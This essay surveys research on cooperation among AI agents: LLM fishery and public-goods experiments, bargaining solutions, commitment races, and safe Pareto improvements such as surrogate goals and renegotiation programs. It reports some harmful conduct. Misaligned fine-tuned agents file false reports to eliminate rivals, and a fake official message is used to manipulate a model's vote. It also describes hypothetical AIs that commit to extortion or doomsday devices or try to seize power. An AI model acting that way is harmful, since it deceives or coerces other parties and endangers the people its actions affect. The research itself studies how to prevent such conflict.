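Agents might find it easier to choose a leader than to agree on laws. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) also uses a setting based on GovSim, but in each round, each candidate writes an agenda and the agents elect one of the candidates. The winner's agenda isn't binding. Prompts give the candidates dispositions ranging from altruistic to competitive.

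With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders, and lasted 128.6% longer. Voters mostly chose candidates who favoured the group. Some of the gain may come from adding altruists rather than from voting, because the leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, while half the members of an eight-agent group with elections had assigned dispositions.

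Elections raised the total catch by a more modest 16.7% when compared with groups whose leader the researchers had appointed. The appointed leader's character mattered a great deal. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest, the average total catch was 221 units under an appointed leader who cared about both itself and the group, 179 under elected leaders, 118 without a leader and 101 under an appointed competitive leader. Faulkner and colleagues see elections as protection against being stuck with a bad leader.

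Some agents can lose even when the group's total catch rises. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents without a leader, each agent caught an average of 5 units before the fish ran out. In one set of groups with elections, altruistic candidates caught about 0.3 units a round, or roughly 2 units over the game. They caught less than agents without a leader, but they probably did better by the preferences in their prompts, which put the group's catch above their own. Whether electing a leader is a Pareto improvement here depends on whether we count an assigned disposition as a preference.

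### Is there a norm behind the behaviour?

Agents may all restrain themselves without sharing a norm. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) point out that the same cooperation can come from shared expectations, strategy or imitation. The cause affects how likely the cooperation is to last. The researchers therefore measured agents' expectations as well as their behavior.

Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent started every round with 10 units, and every unit contributed to the pot returned 0.4 units to each member of the group. In some versions, the researchers privately asked each agent after every round what it thought agents typically contributed and what they ought to contribute. They also tested letting agents discuss their choices and using agents' ratings of one another to determine who joined which group.

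Asking agents about expectations raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 units. The agents' later prompts included their earlier answers, so the questions changed the behaviour they were meant to explain. Agents also came to agree with one another, more closely about what was typical than about what was right. In three of the models, agents moved their next contribution towards what they had said agents ought to give, but GPT-4o-mini agents didn't measurably do so.

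A norm also needs agents to respond to breaches. The agents gave low contributors worse ratings, which made it harder for them to start new groups, but the low ratings did little to raise their next contributions. Discussion had an effect more than five times as large. Muralidharan and colleagues found shared expectations in these populations, but only weak signs that social pressure made agents comply with them. Three of the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

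### Enforcement as a weapon

When agents can punish rule-breaking, some use that power against their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) mixed equal numbers of rule-abiding and misaligned agents in three simulations: a fishery adapted from GovSim, a social media market and a competition between chatbots. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused from the game.

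The researchers had fine-tuned some of the misaligned agents on bad advice and insecure code, with no training on reporting. In the social media and chatbot simulations, these agents still filed false reports against their competitors, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. An agent competing for customers benefits from removing any competitor, while an agent that shares a lake gains most from removing those who overfish.

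Both researchers' better designs keep a reliability score for each agent and impose growing penalties for repeated false reports. The best design removed half as many good agents as the simple rule did while removing the same number of bad ones, although no design was best in every setting. People designed them, so the agents didn't have to discover or agree to them. These rules also show why we can't judge a new rule by its text alone, because a reporting rule that protects honest agents when everyone uses it honestly can leave them worse off once some agents use it strategically.

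Votes are open to manipulation too. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve an expulsion it normally rejected. The most effective message was a fake official correction that falsely stated that fish were scarce and the victim had agreed to leave. It raised approval from 3 of 40 votes to 37.

### What imitation of human text could explain

Language models learn from text in which people argue about overfishing, taxation, banishment and fair trials. They may write sensible laws because they have read about similar ones, without working out what the game requires. Rehm's agents wrote laws for progressive taxes and means-tested welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed a law to save fish until the population could grow, though the population in this game never grows.

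Imitation could also explain why small changes in wording had such large effects, since an agent with settled goals would be harder to sway. In another experiment, Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would expel one named agent, and sometimes added a short note to the prompt. Under fatal scarcity, models accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community and 2.5% with a note about self-interest. The duty note also promised a reward for sacrifice, so it changed more than the tone. A note that expulsion required proof of wrongdoing and a prior warning reduced support for expelling someone else by 28 percentage points, while a note that the expelled agent would die reduced it by only 10.

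The legal language is even more prominent when laws have no consequences. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), ten open-source models proposed rules for AI-related cases such as a self-driving car crash, argued for them and voted. Winning proposals earned points, but no rule took effect, so the models had no stake in whether their rules would work. In mixed groups, appeals to justice made up roughly 40% to 60% of their arguments and appeals to legality another 15% to 25%. Arguments about overall welfare, which come closest to the reasoning behind a Pareto improvement, were rare. Hota and Jokinen warn against mistaking statistical mimicry of legal writing for legal reasoning.

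In groups made up of one model, agents returned a previous vote 45% of the time, compared with 16% in mixed groups. But the single-model groups had five members and the mixed groups had ten, so an agent voting at random would have returned a vote twice as often in the smaller groups. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that similar agents form alliances more readily.

Some of the behaviour in Rehm's experiments does vary with the stakes. Without an added note, models accepted their own expulsion 4% of the time when fish were abundant, compared with 34% under fatal scarcity. A stocked treasury cut the expulsion laws they proposed from 147 to 49. The models could still be imitating human writing, which also depicts sacrifice mostly in emergencies and sharing when there is something to share.

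Cooperation learned from human writing can still be useful, and it may spare AI systems from rediscovering how to manage a fishery. But the argument for convergence is supposed to apply to capable agents with any goals, and models trained on much the same text don't represent that range well. The agents in Rehm's groups were even more alike, since all five voters were copies of the same model.

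## Disagreement over which improvement to adopt

Two agents that know each other's payoffs and can make binding commitments may still fail to agree on a better rule, because there are usually many efficient rules and each divides the gains differently. In the Bargaining Table, a game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two players simultaneously each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of that value. With ten disks, the players can agree on every disk in 1,024 ways. All are equilibria, and all are efficient because one player can gain only if the other loses.

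Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that solving the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't solve such problems. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would welcome mutual cooperation and lack only a way to reach it, whereas players in a bargaining problem could carry out any of several improvements but want different ones. DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that an agent would overcome this problem by becoming more capable, because the obstacle is the other agent, which may be getting more capable too.

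### Two principles for dividing one unit

Economists have proposed several principles for choosing among efficient deals. Most start from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the parties' utilities from a deal and $d_1$ and $d_2$ their utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the deal that maximises the product of the gains:

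$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, is the efficient deal at which the two parties' gains are in the same ratio as the largest gains each could get.

Suppose Row and Column must divide one unit of computing time, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Row's utility is its share, $x$. Column's is the square root of its share, $\sqrt{1-x}$, so each additional piece is worth less to it than the last. The Nash solution maximises $x\sqrt{1-x}$, which gives $x = 2/3$. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is 1 for each, so $x = \sqrt{1-x}$ and $x \approx 0.618$. The table adds a third principle, maximising the sum of the utilities.

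| Principle | Row's share | Column's share | Row's utility | Column's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Largest total | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

If Row insists on the Nash solution and Column on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Row demands 0.667 and Column demands 0.382. These demands total 1.049, about a twentieth more than the one unit available, so they reach no deal and neither gets anything.

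Reasoning harder wouldn't show either of them to be wrong. Both solutions are efficient and impartial, and unlike the largest-total principle, neither depends on the scale we use for a party's utility. Doubling all of Column's numbers wouldn't change what Column wants, but the largest-total principle would then give Column the whole unit.

Removing options that nobody would take can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but not the Nash solution. Suppose a new law stops Row from ever getting more than 0.8. Row's Nash share stays at 0.667, because that deal is still available and still has the highest product. Its Kalai-Smorodinsky share drops from 0.618 to 0.542, because the most Row could get has fallen. Row can reasonably object that a cap it was never going to reach shouldn't reduce its share, and Column can just as reasonably reply that Row's prospects have become worse.

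One argument that capable agents would settle on the Nash solution is that, as *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) notes, theorists have shown that rational players who take turns making offers converge to it. But this assumes that the agents bargain by taking turns, and Column has a reason to prefer some other procedure because it does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

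In this example, Row gains only 0.049 by getting its way and loses 0.618 if neither side yields, so it should insist only if it is at least 93% sure that Column will give in. Column's threshold is also about 93%. Agents that could see and revise each other's demands would therefore have little reason to fight. A fight is more likely if they fix their demands before they meet.

### Agents trained apart

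Stastny and colleagues tested this with small learning agents, years before researchers had language models negotiate routinely. One of their games has these payoffs:

| | Column plays B | Column plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The total payoff is largest when both players choose B, and whoever is worse off gets the most when both choose S. Tossing a fair coin between these two outcomes gives the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, the pair with the largest product. If the game were symmetrical, with payoffs of 3 and 2 for one outcome and 2 and 3 for the other, the coin toss would be best by every impartial principle.

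The researchers trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs. Some agents learned by anticipating how their opponent would learn. Others played a form of tit for tat that aimed at a stated principle, such as the largest total payoff, and punished departures from it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and another game with one obvious cooperative outcome, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, agents that shared a principle did slightly worse with new partners than with their training partners, and agents with different principles did much worse. In one game, some agents also treated a different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it.

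Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. An agent that noticed its partner following a different principle picked again from its own list, and coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If one agent accepts either of two principles and its partner accepts only one of them, they end up following the one the partner accepts. Each agent therefore has a reason to shorten its list, but if both do, the lists may not overlap and coordination would fail.

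Language models have read much of the same text, so they might disagree less about what is fair. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that models negotiating over shared resources asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds. Almost half of those rounds had a poor outcome, because the agents' projects needed different amounts and neither agent had asked about the other's needs. An equal split is a norm both sides can guess, which helps them avoid a clash, but here it often wasted resources.

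*From Chats to Markets* (2026) had models bargain as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. They reached agreements easily, but Claude came close to the Pareto frontier in only 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. For each model, only about 8% of deals were both efficient and fairly even. The models in these two studies could bargain freely, so the results provide little evidence about agents that have already bound themselves to rival principles.

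### Binding oneself first

An agent may want to fix its demand early because a fixed demand can force the other side to yield. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can lead to a race to commit first. The post is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat. Whoever commits first can therefore get much more. An agent is first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, even if it didn't commit earlier in time.

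Two agents can also commit without knowing about each other's commitment. Clifton gives a version of Chicken in which both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who has to choose without knowing the other's choice does better by going straight if the chance that the other swerves is above 90%. If each driver thinks this chance is 95%, each expects 0.45 from committing to go straight and −0.05 from swerving, so both commit and they crash.

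This can happen even if the agents aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to resist and severely punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war. Row and Column would be in the same position if each had bound itself to punish the other for asking too much.

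People can rarely bind themselves so completely. Two human negotiators whose demands add up to 1.049 can notice the overlap and back down with some embarrassment. An AI might be able to make a demand irrevocable just by changing its own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it can build trust but can also enable extortion and prevent agents from backing out when something goes wrong. Human law blocks some harmful uses. Clifton points out that people can sign enforceable contracts, but the law doesn't usually let them arrange to be jailed if they fail to carry out a threat.

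Being able to see each other's commitments can keep agents from making incompatible ones, but it also gives them more reason to commit. A country that watches its rival closely can spot a doomsday device under construction and avoid building its own at the same time. However, a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. The riskiest arrangement may be one in which agents can prove their commitments only after a delay, because each has a reason to commit early and both can do so before learning what the other has done.

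Kokotajlo argues that even an agent clever enough to be dangerous might not foresee the disaster, because the pressure to commit before thinking the matter through could lead it to bind itself while it is still less wise than it will later become. Kokotajlo hopes that capable AIs will see through the argument for haste, and isn't certain the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claimed that a superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating.

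Agents might also avoid the race to commit first by being updateless, which means acting on the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about the situation. A rival then gains nothing by committing early, because the updateless agent's policy doesn't respond to the commitment. This could prevent commitments that an agent would regret simply because it hadn't thought of a better option. But DiGiovanni points out that if both agents ignore each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken, where each must choose without knowing what the other will do.

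### Just enough refusal

An agent that accepts every unfair offer invites more of them, but it would lose many deals if it refused them all. As a middle course, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that an agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than the agent thinks is fair. Suppose an agent thinks a fair deal would give each side 12, and both get 8 without a deal. If it accepted 11 and the other side got 13, it would be rewarding a self-serving idea of fairness. If it accepted 10 and the other side got 11, the other side would have done better by agreeing to the fair deal, and both would still do better than with no deal.

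Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) explains a later version of Yudkowsky's idea, in which a player randomly refuses some unfair offers. One player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder considers 5 dollars each fair, and the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6. The responder accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than 5 dollars and would have done better with a fair offer. If the proposer offers 1 dollar, the responder accepts with probability slightly below 5/9.

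The same method would help Row and Column. If Row demands 0.667 and Column thinks 0.618 is fair, Column accepts with a probability just below 0.618/0.667, or about 93%. Row's expected payoff is then slightly less than 0.618, and the deal fails about 7% of the time instead of always. Agents with slightly different ideas of fairness can therefore cooperate most of the time.

The responder must also know what the proposal is worth to the proposer. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about this not to give in to threats at all, which would bring back much of the conflict. If second offers were allowed, a proposer could offer 1 dollar and, if that failed, offer 5. The proposer would get about 7.2 dollars on average, so the responder has to refuse to reopen the bargaining, even though a better offer might come from an honest change of circumstances.

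The proposal also takes the responder's idea of fairness as given, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. *Cooperative Oracles*, a formal treatment from 2017, gives each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. One reply to Yudkowsky's post suggests that each agent should get what the other thinks is its fair share. Row would get 0.618, Column would get 0.333, and 0.049 would go to waste, a much smaller loss than a fight. But an agent's idea of fairness would then affect only the other's payoff, so the agent could threaten to adopt a harsher one without losing anything.

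### When the other side committed earlier

Refusing unfair demands just often enough makes them unprofitable for a proposer who knows the responder's policy. DiGiovanni objects that a proposer who had already committed to such a demand, expecting a different policy, won't withdraw it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a proposer commits to keeping 9 of the 10 dollars, and believes that 10% of responders accept anything while the rest accept 5/9 of the time. It expects

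$$0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 9 = 5.4,$$

which is more than the 5 it would get from a fair offer. To deter it, the other responders would have to accept less than 51% of the time. If the proposer believes that 40% of responders accept anything, the rest would have to accept less than 26% of the time. If it believes that more than five in nine do, no amount of refusal by the others is enough. The less resistance proposers expect, the more deals responders must destroy to discourage them, and refusing has no effect on a proposer that is already bound.

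A responder might try to preempt this by making its policy known early and holding to it whatever the proposer does. But the proposer has the same reason to make its demand early and hold to it. It could reason that most responders will give in once they see that the demand can't change. The structure of the problem doesn't determine which of them should adapt.

The difficulty would disappear if nearly all capable agents used the fair policy and expected each other to use it. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to think they would. Capable agents might converge on the best way to factor a number, because the number doesn't depend on who is factoring it, but the best way to bargain depends on which opponents an agent is likely to meet. Agents with different histories may have met, or may expect to meet, very different opponents. Even two agents with the same decision theory could model the situation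 differently or notice different evidence.

DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. Random refusal also limits the damage when the two sides have similar ideas of fairness, even if the other side has already committed. It helps much less when those ideas differ widely, since an offer of $1 out of $10 would still be refused about 44% of the time.

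### Rules for choosing rules

Row and Column could stop arguing about the split and discuss how to choose between the two solutions. Suppose they agree to hold a lottery that picks the Nash split with probability $p$ and the Kalai-Smorodinsky split otherwise. They still have to choose $p$. If Row applies the Nash principle to $p$, it gets $p = 1$, because the Nash split has the highest product of any possible deal. If Column applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle, it gets $p \approx 0.53$.

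Row and Column could hold a second lottery to settle the dispute about the first. If each applies the same principle again, Row still wants the Nash split for certain, while Column now accepts it with a probability of about 77%. The gap shrinks each time, but only because Column keeps moving towards Row's preferred split, which gives Column a reason to reject the procedure. If Column instead defends 0.618 because it gives both parties equal utility, equality requires $p = 0$ at every stage, and the dispute repeats indefinitely.

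Yudkowsky's 2013 post also describes a more practical procedure. Each agent starts from the deal it thinks is fair, then lists fallbacks that are increasingly unfair to itself and slightly worse for the other side. For example, it might start at 100 each, then accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other agent, then 96 and 98. Unless the agents' ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists should meet at a deal that wastes something but is better than a fight. DiGiovanni agrees that if both agents adopted this procedure, it would work and wouldn't reward greed.

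But one of the AIs might refuse to adopt the procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure. It also expects Friendly to demand more with the procedure, because a clash would then do less damage, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure, which is harder than checking what a program does.

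Stastny and colleagues hope that agents could learn to deliberate together about principles, for example by discussing which properties a bargaining solution should have. Their framework also allows for higher-order norms, which govern how agents switch between norms, but agents can disagree about those too. Higher-order norms resolve a dispute only if the agents agree more about them than about the original norms. This is possible but not guaranteed. For example, two parties that disagree about how to split something may both accept a coin toss.

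The dispute can end at any level if both agents already expect the same answer. That answer need not be the best available. An equal split or a rule that their developers agreed on would do. Stastny and colleagues worry mainly about companies that train negotiating systems separately and release them without coordinating. Companies could agree on common principles beforehand, while mistakes are still easy to correct. They would face their own bargaining problem, because each would prefer principles that favour its own system, but they could negotiate before any system had made an irrevocable commitment.

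## Improving the outcome of conflict without agreeing on a fair split

Row and Column got nothing because each insisted on its own idea of a fair split. The remedies discussed so far try to bring such demands closer together. Another approach leaves the demands alone and changes what happens when they clash, so that a failed negotiation does less damage. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The formal case that self-interested agents would adopt SPIs is perhaps the strongest for any rule change considered here.

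### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of expert strategists, which chooses whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country that meets an unarmed one invades it and gets 5, while the other gets −5. Raising an army is therefore always better, so both commissions do it and then face a version of Chicken.

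The parliaments can improve on this by giving their commissions new instructions. Each commission must still choose between demanding and yielding, but it may not raise an army. It must also treat a clash of demands as if it were a war worth −3 to its country, even though a clash between two unarmed countries is actually worth 1 to each.

| What the commissions choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the new instructions |
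|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the commissions make the same choices they would have made with armies, the only change is that war no longer happens. Each parliament's instructions take effect only if the other parliament gives matching ones, because a country that disarmed alone would be invaded.

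The change is safe only with the pretence about the −3. If the commissions knew that a clash was harmless, demanding would be the better choice whatever the other side did, so both would always demand and each country would get 1. That would be worse for a country that would otherwise have won the desert and got 2.

In general, let $\Pi(G)$ be the outcome that the representatives reach in game $G$. A new game $G'$ is an SPI on $G$ if

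$$u_i(\Pi(G')) \ge u_i(\Pi(G)) \quad \text{for every player } i, \text{ with certainty.}$$

Applying the definition of a Pareto-improving rule change required predicting play under both the old and the new rules. Here the parliaments need to know only that the commissions would make corresponding choices in the two games, not how often either would demand the desert. If each demanded it a quarter of the time, for example, the new instructions would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

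Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions from the game doesn't affect their choices. The second is that representatives play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider these assumptions very weak, which is right for an ideal strategist. The assumptions are less safe for language models, since small changes in wording had large effects on how Rehm's agents voted.

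Sometimes one side can make the improvement alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot is tempted to steal it, so the second checks on it constantly, which slows both down. The robots also disagree about which of two projects to do. The first robot's owner can commit it never to steal and have it value each combination of projects exactly as it would have under theft and constant checks. The second robot then has no reason to check, and the dispute over projects should turn out as before.

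The parliaments also need a way to hold each other to the instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players who can submit programs that read each other can implement any SPI in equilibrium, as long as each player's default payoff is at least the minimum the others could force on it. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs that rely only on promises that others can see being broken by watching the game. One kind uses a token game, in which players promise what they will do after each combination of announcements, then make announcements that have no effect of their own. Aliceland and Bobbesia could each announce "demand" or "yield" and then divide the desert accordingly, without using armies. Checking whether a country kept its promise is easier than checking an AI's source code, but proof of a broken promise does little to help a country that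 has already been invaded.

Finding an SPI can also take a lot of computation. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game. The problem becomes easy if players can invent new actions and attach any achievable payoffs to them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find fast methods for some kinds of promise and similar obstacles for others.

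### Threats against something harmless

Oesterheld proposed a simpler version of the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal people give an AI agent so that others will aim threats at something those people don't care about.

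Suppose Alice wants $400 from Bob, whose AI agent handles his money. She threatens to spend $100 on advertisements that would cost Bob $1,000 in lost business, and the agent gives in to threats like this 70% of the time. Alice expects to gain $250, which is 70% of $400 minus 30% of $100. Bob expects to lose $580, of which $280 comes from paying Alice and $300 from the advertisements. Now suppose Bob's agent treats the advertisements and Alice burning $100 of her own money as equally bad. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. She still expects to gain $250, but Bob expects to lose only $280.

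The goal removes only the damage from threats that fail. It doesn't protect Bob from extortion, because his agent still gives in as often as before. But Bob doesn't have to work out how strong Alice's bargaining position is, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. Alice also has no reason to object, whereas she would if Bob's agent vowed never to give in.

In this example Alice has no reason to prefer the new threat either. Bob's agent could give her one by treating a threat to burn $90 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements, which would raise her expected gain to $253. The agent could instead become less willing to give in to threats of advertising, but that might backfire if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal, because she would keep making the harmful threat and carry it out more often.

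The agent must also respond to the threat of burning money in nearly the same way as to the threat of advertisements, and Alice must be able to trust that it does. If she suspects that it cares less about the money, she will go back to the advertisements. If it cares more, she can extract more from Bob than before.

### Giving language models a surrogate goal

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can match their reactions in this way. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn the same amount of money. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread rumours about the restaurant or to burn its own money. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how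 often the model gave in to the threat to burn money with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

In the simplest method, the researchers explained surrogate goals to the model in a prompt and asked it to adopt one. In another, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to the ordinary threat.

A third method divided the task into three steps. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat. It then responded to the rewritten scenario in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals, so it couldn't discount the threat as harmless. The researchers also tried this method with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

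Fine-tuning matched the original reactions best, and the three-step method was almost as good. The simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed the models' reactions to ordinary threats.

A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. It should not, for example, lead an agent to waste its owner's resources on stopping an art installation that burns banknotes. To test for this, the researchers wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the models' choices.

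| Method | Match with original reactions to threats | Approximate change in choices when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering directly | Poor | More than 10% |
| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Poor | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1% to 5% |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects. If the model finds no threat to burn money, it answers as if it had no surrogate goal. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests, mostly because it more often refused to answer, but didn't lower GPT-4's scores.

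These results show that a surrogate goal is technically feasible in simple cases. The models were already old when the paper appeared, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused so often to rewrite threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add detailed instructions before they could run their tests.

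The agents also had only two options, to give in or not. A real business might answer a threat of hostile advertising with its own advertising, but a threat to burn money has no obvious equivalent response. The experiment had no threatener in Alice's position, so it didn't test whether one would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

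### A program that renegotiates

Surrogate goals work by changing what an agent cares about. DiGiovanni and colleagues get a similar effect from programs that can read each other. Their example is the Scheduling Game, in which two people's AI assistants each name a time slot, and the meeting takes place only if they name the same one.

| What the assistants name | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
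| Both name slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Programs that can read each other can still fail to agree here. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 has probably submitted a program that names slot 2 unless it meets a program that always names slot 1, in which case it names slot 1 too. Against that program, player 1 gets 3 by always naming slot 1. Player 1 is guaranteed 1 if it always names slot 2, so always naming slot 1 is better if it thinks the chance that player 2's program will switch to slot 1 is more than one third. If player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, each player's program always names a different slot and both players get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium because each player does the best it can given its beliefs, even though those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

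A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a rule that proposes replacements for bad outcomes. Each replacement must be at least as good for both players as the outcome it replaces. The program runs as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, play the default against it and stop.
2. Work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
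3. Compare the replacements that the two programs propose for that outcome.
4. If the proposals match, play this program's part in the replacement.
5. If they don't match, do what the default would have done.

Suppose each player's default is to hold out for their own favourite slot, and both programs propose slot 3 whenever the defaults choose different slots. The programs check that the defaults clash and that the proposals match, so the players meet at slot 3 and each gets 1 instead of 0. If one player's default were to accept the other's favourite slot, they would still meet there, so the player who gets their favourite slot loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate.

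This makes renegotiation an SPI, but each player must also want to use it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by putting its chosen program inside a renegotiation program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, both players act as they would have anyway. If the proposals match, both do at least as well. The proof shows only that players weakly prefer renegotiation, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will renegotiate.

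The proof also assumes players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. More precisely, a program that doesn't end up renegotiating must treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated that program's default. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would do otherwise, since the renegotiation program behaves just as its default would towards such a program. But a program could break the assumption by accident. Suppose player 2's program chooses slot 1 only if player 1's program is the exact text "always slot 1". If player 1 uses a renegotiation program with that same default, player 2's program will choose slot 2, and player 1 will get 0 instead of 3. Agents would therefore have to respond to what a program does instead of how it is written.

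The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé did this work, researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. It gives an example with higher stakes, in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. As renegotiation programs, they could make the same demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to seize power without using such a device. Powell's simulated war works in the same way, and the Center cites single combat as a historical precedent.

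### What each player is guaranteed

Agents could disagree about which replacement to use, just as they disagreed about the original split. If player 1 proposed replacing every clash with slot 1 and player 2 proposed slot 2, their proposals would not match and both would get 0 again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program names a set of acceptable replacements. If the two sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to choose an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Players have no conflict of interest over the rule, because they can adjust their sets to get the same results from any rule. They do have to agree on one, much as they have to agree on a programming language.

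What each player can secure in this way depends on its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. The pair of these payoffs is the Pareto meet minimum. If $E$ is the set of efficient outcomes, player $i$'s part of it is

$$\min_{a \in E} u_i(a).$$

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are meeting at slot 1, meeting at slot 2, and any lottery between them. Each player's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), which is what they get by meeting at slot 3. Slot 3 is inefficient because moving the meeting to slot 1 would give player 1 two more points without changing player 2's payoff.

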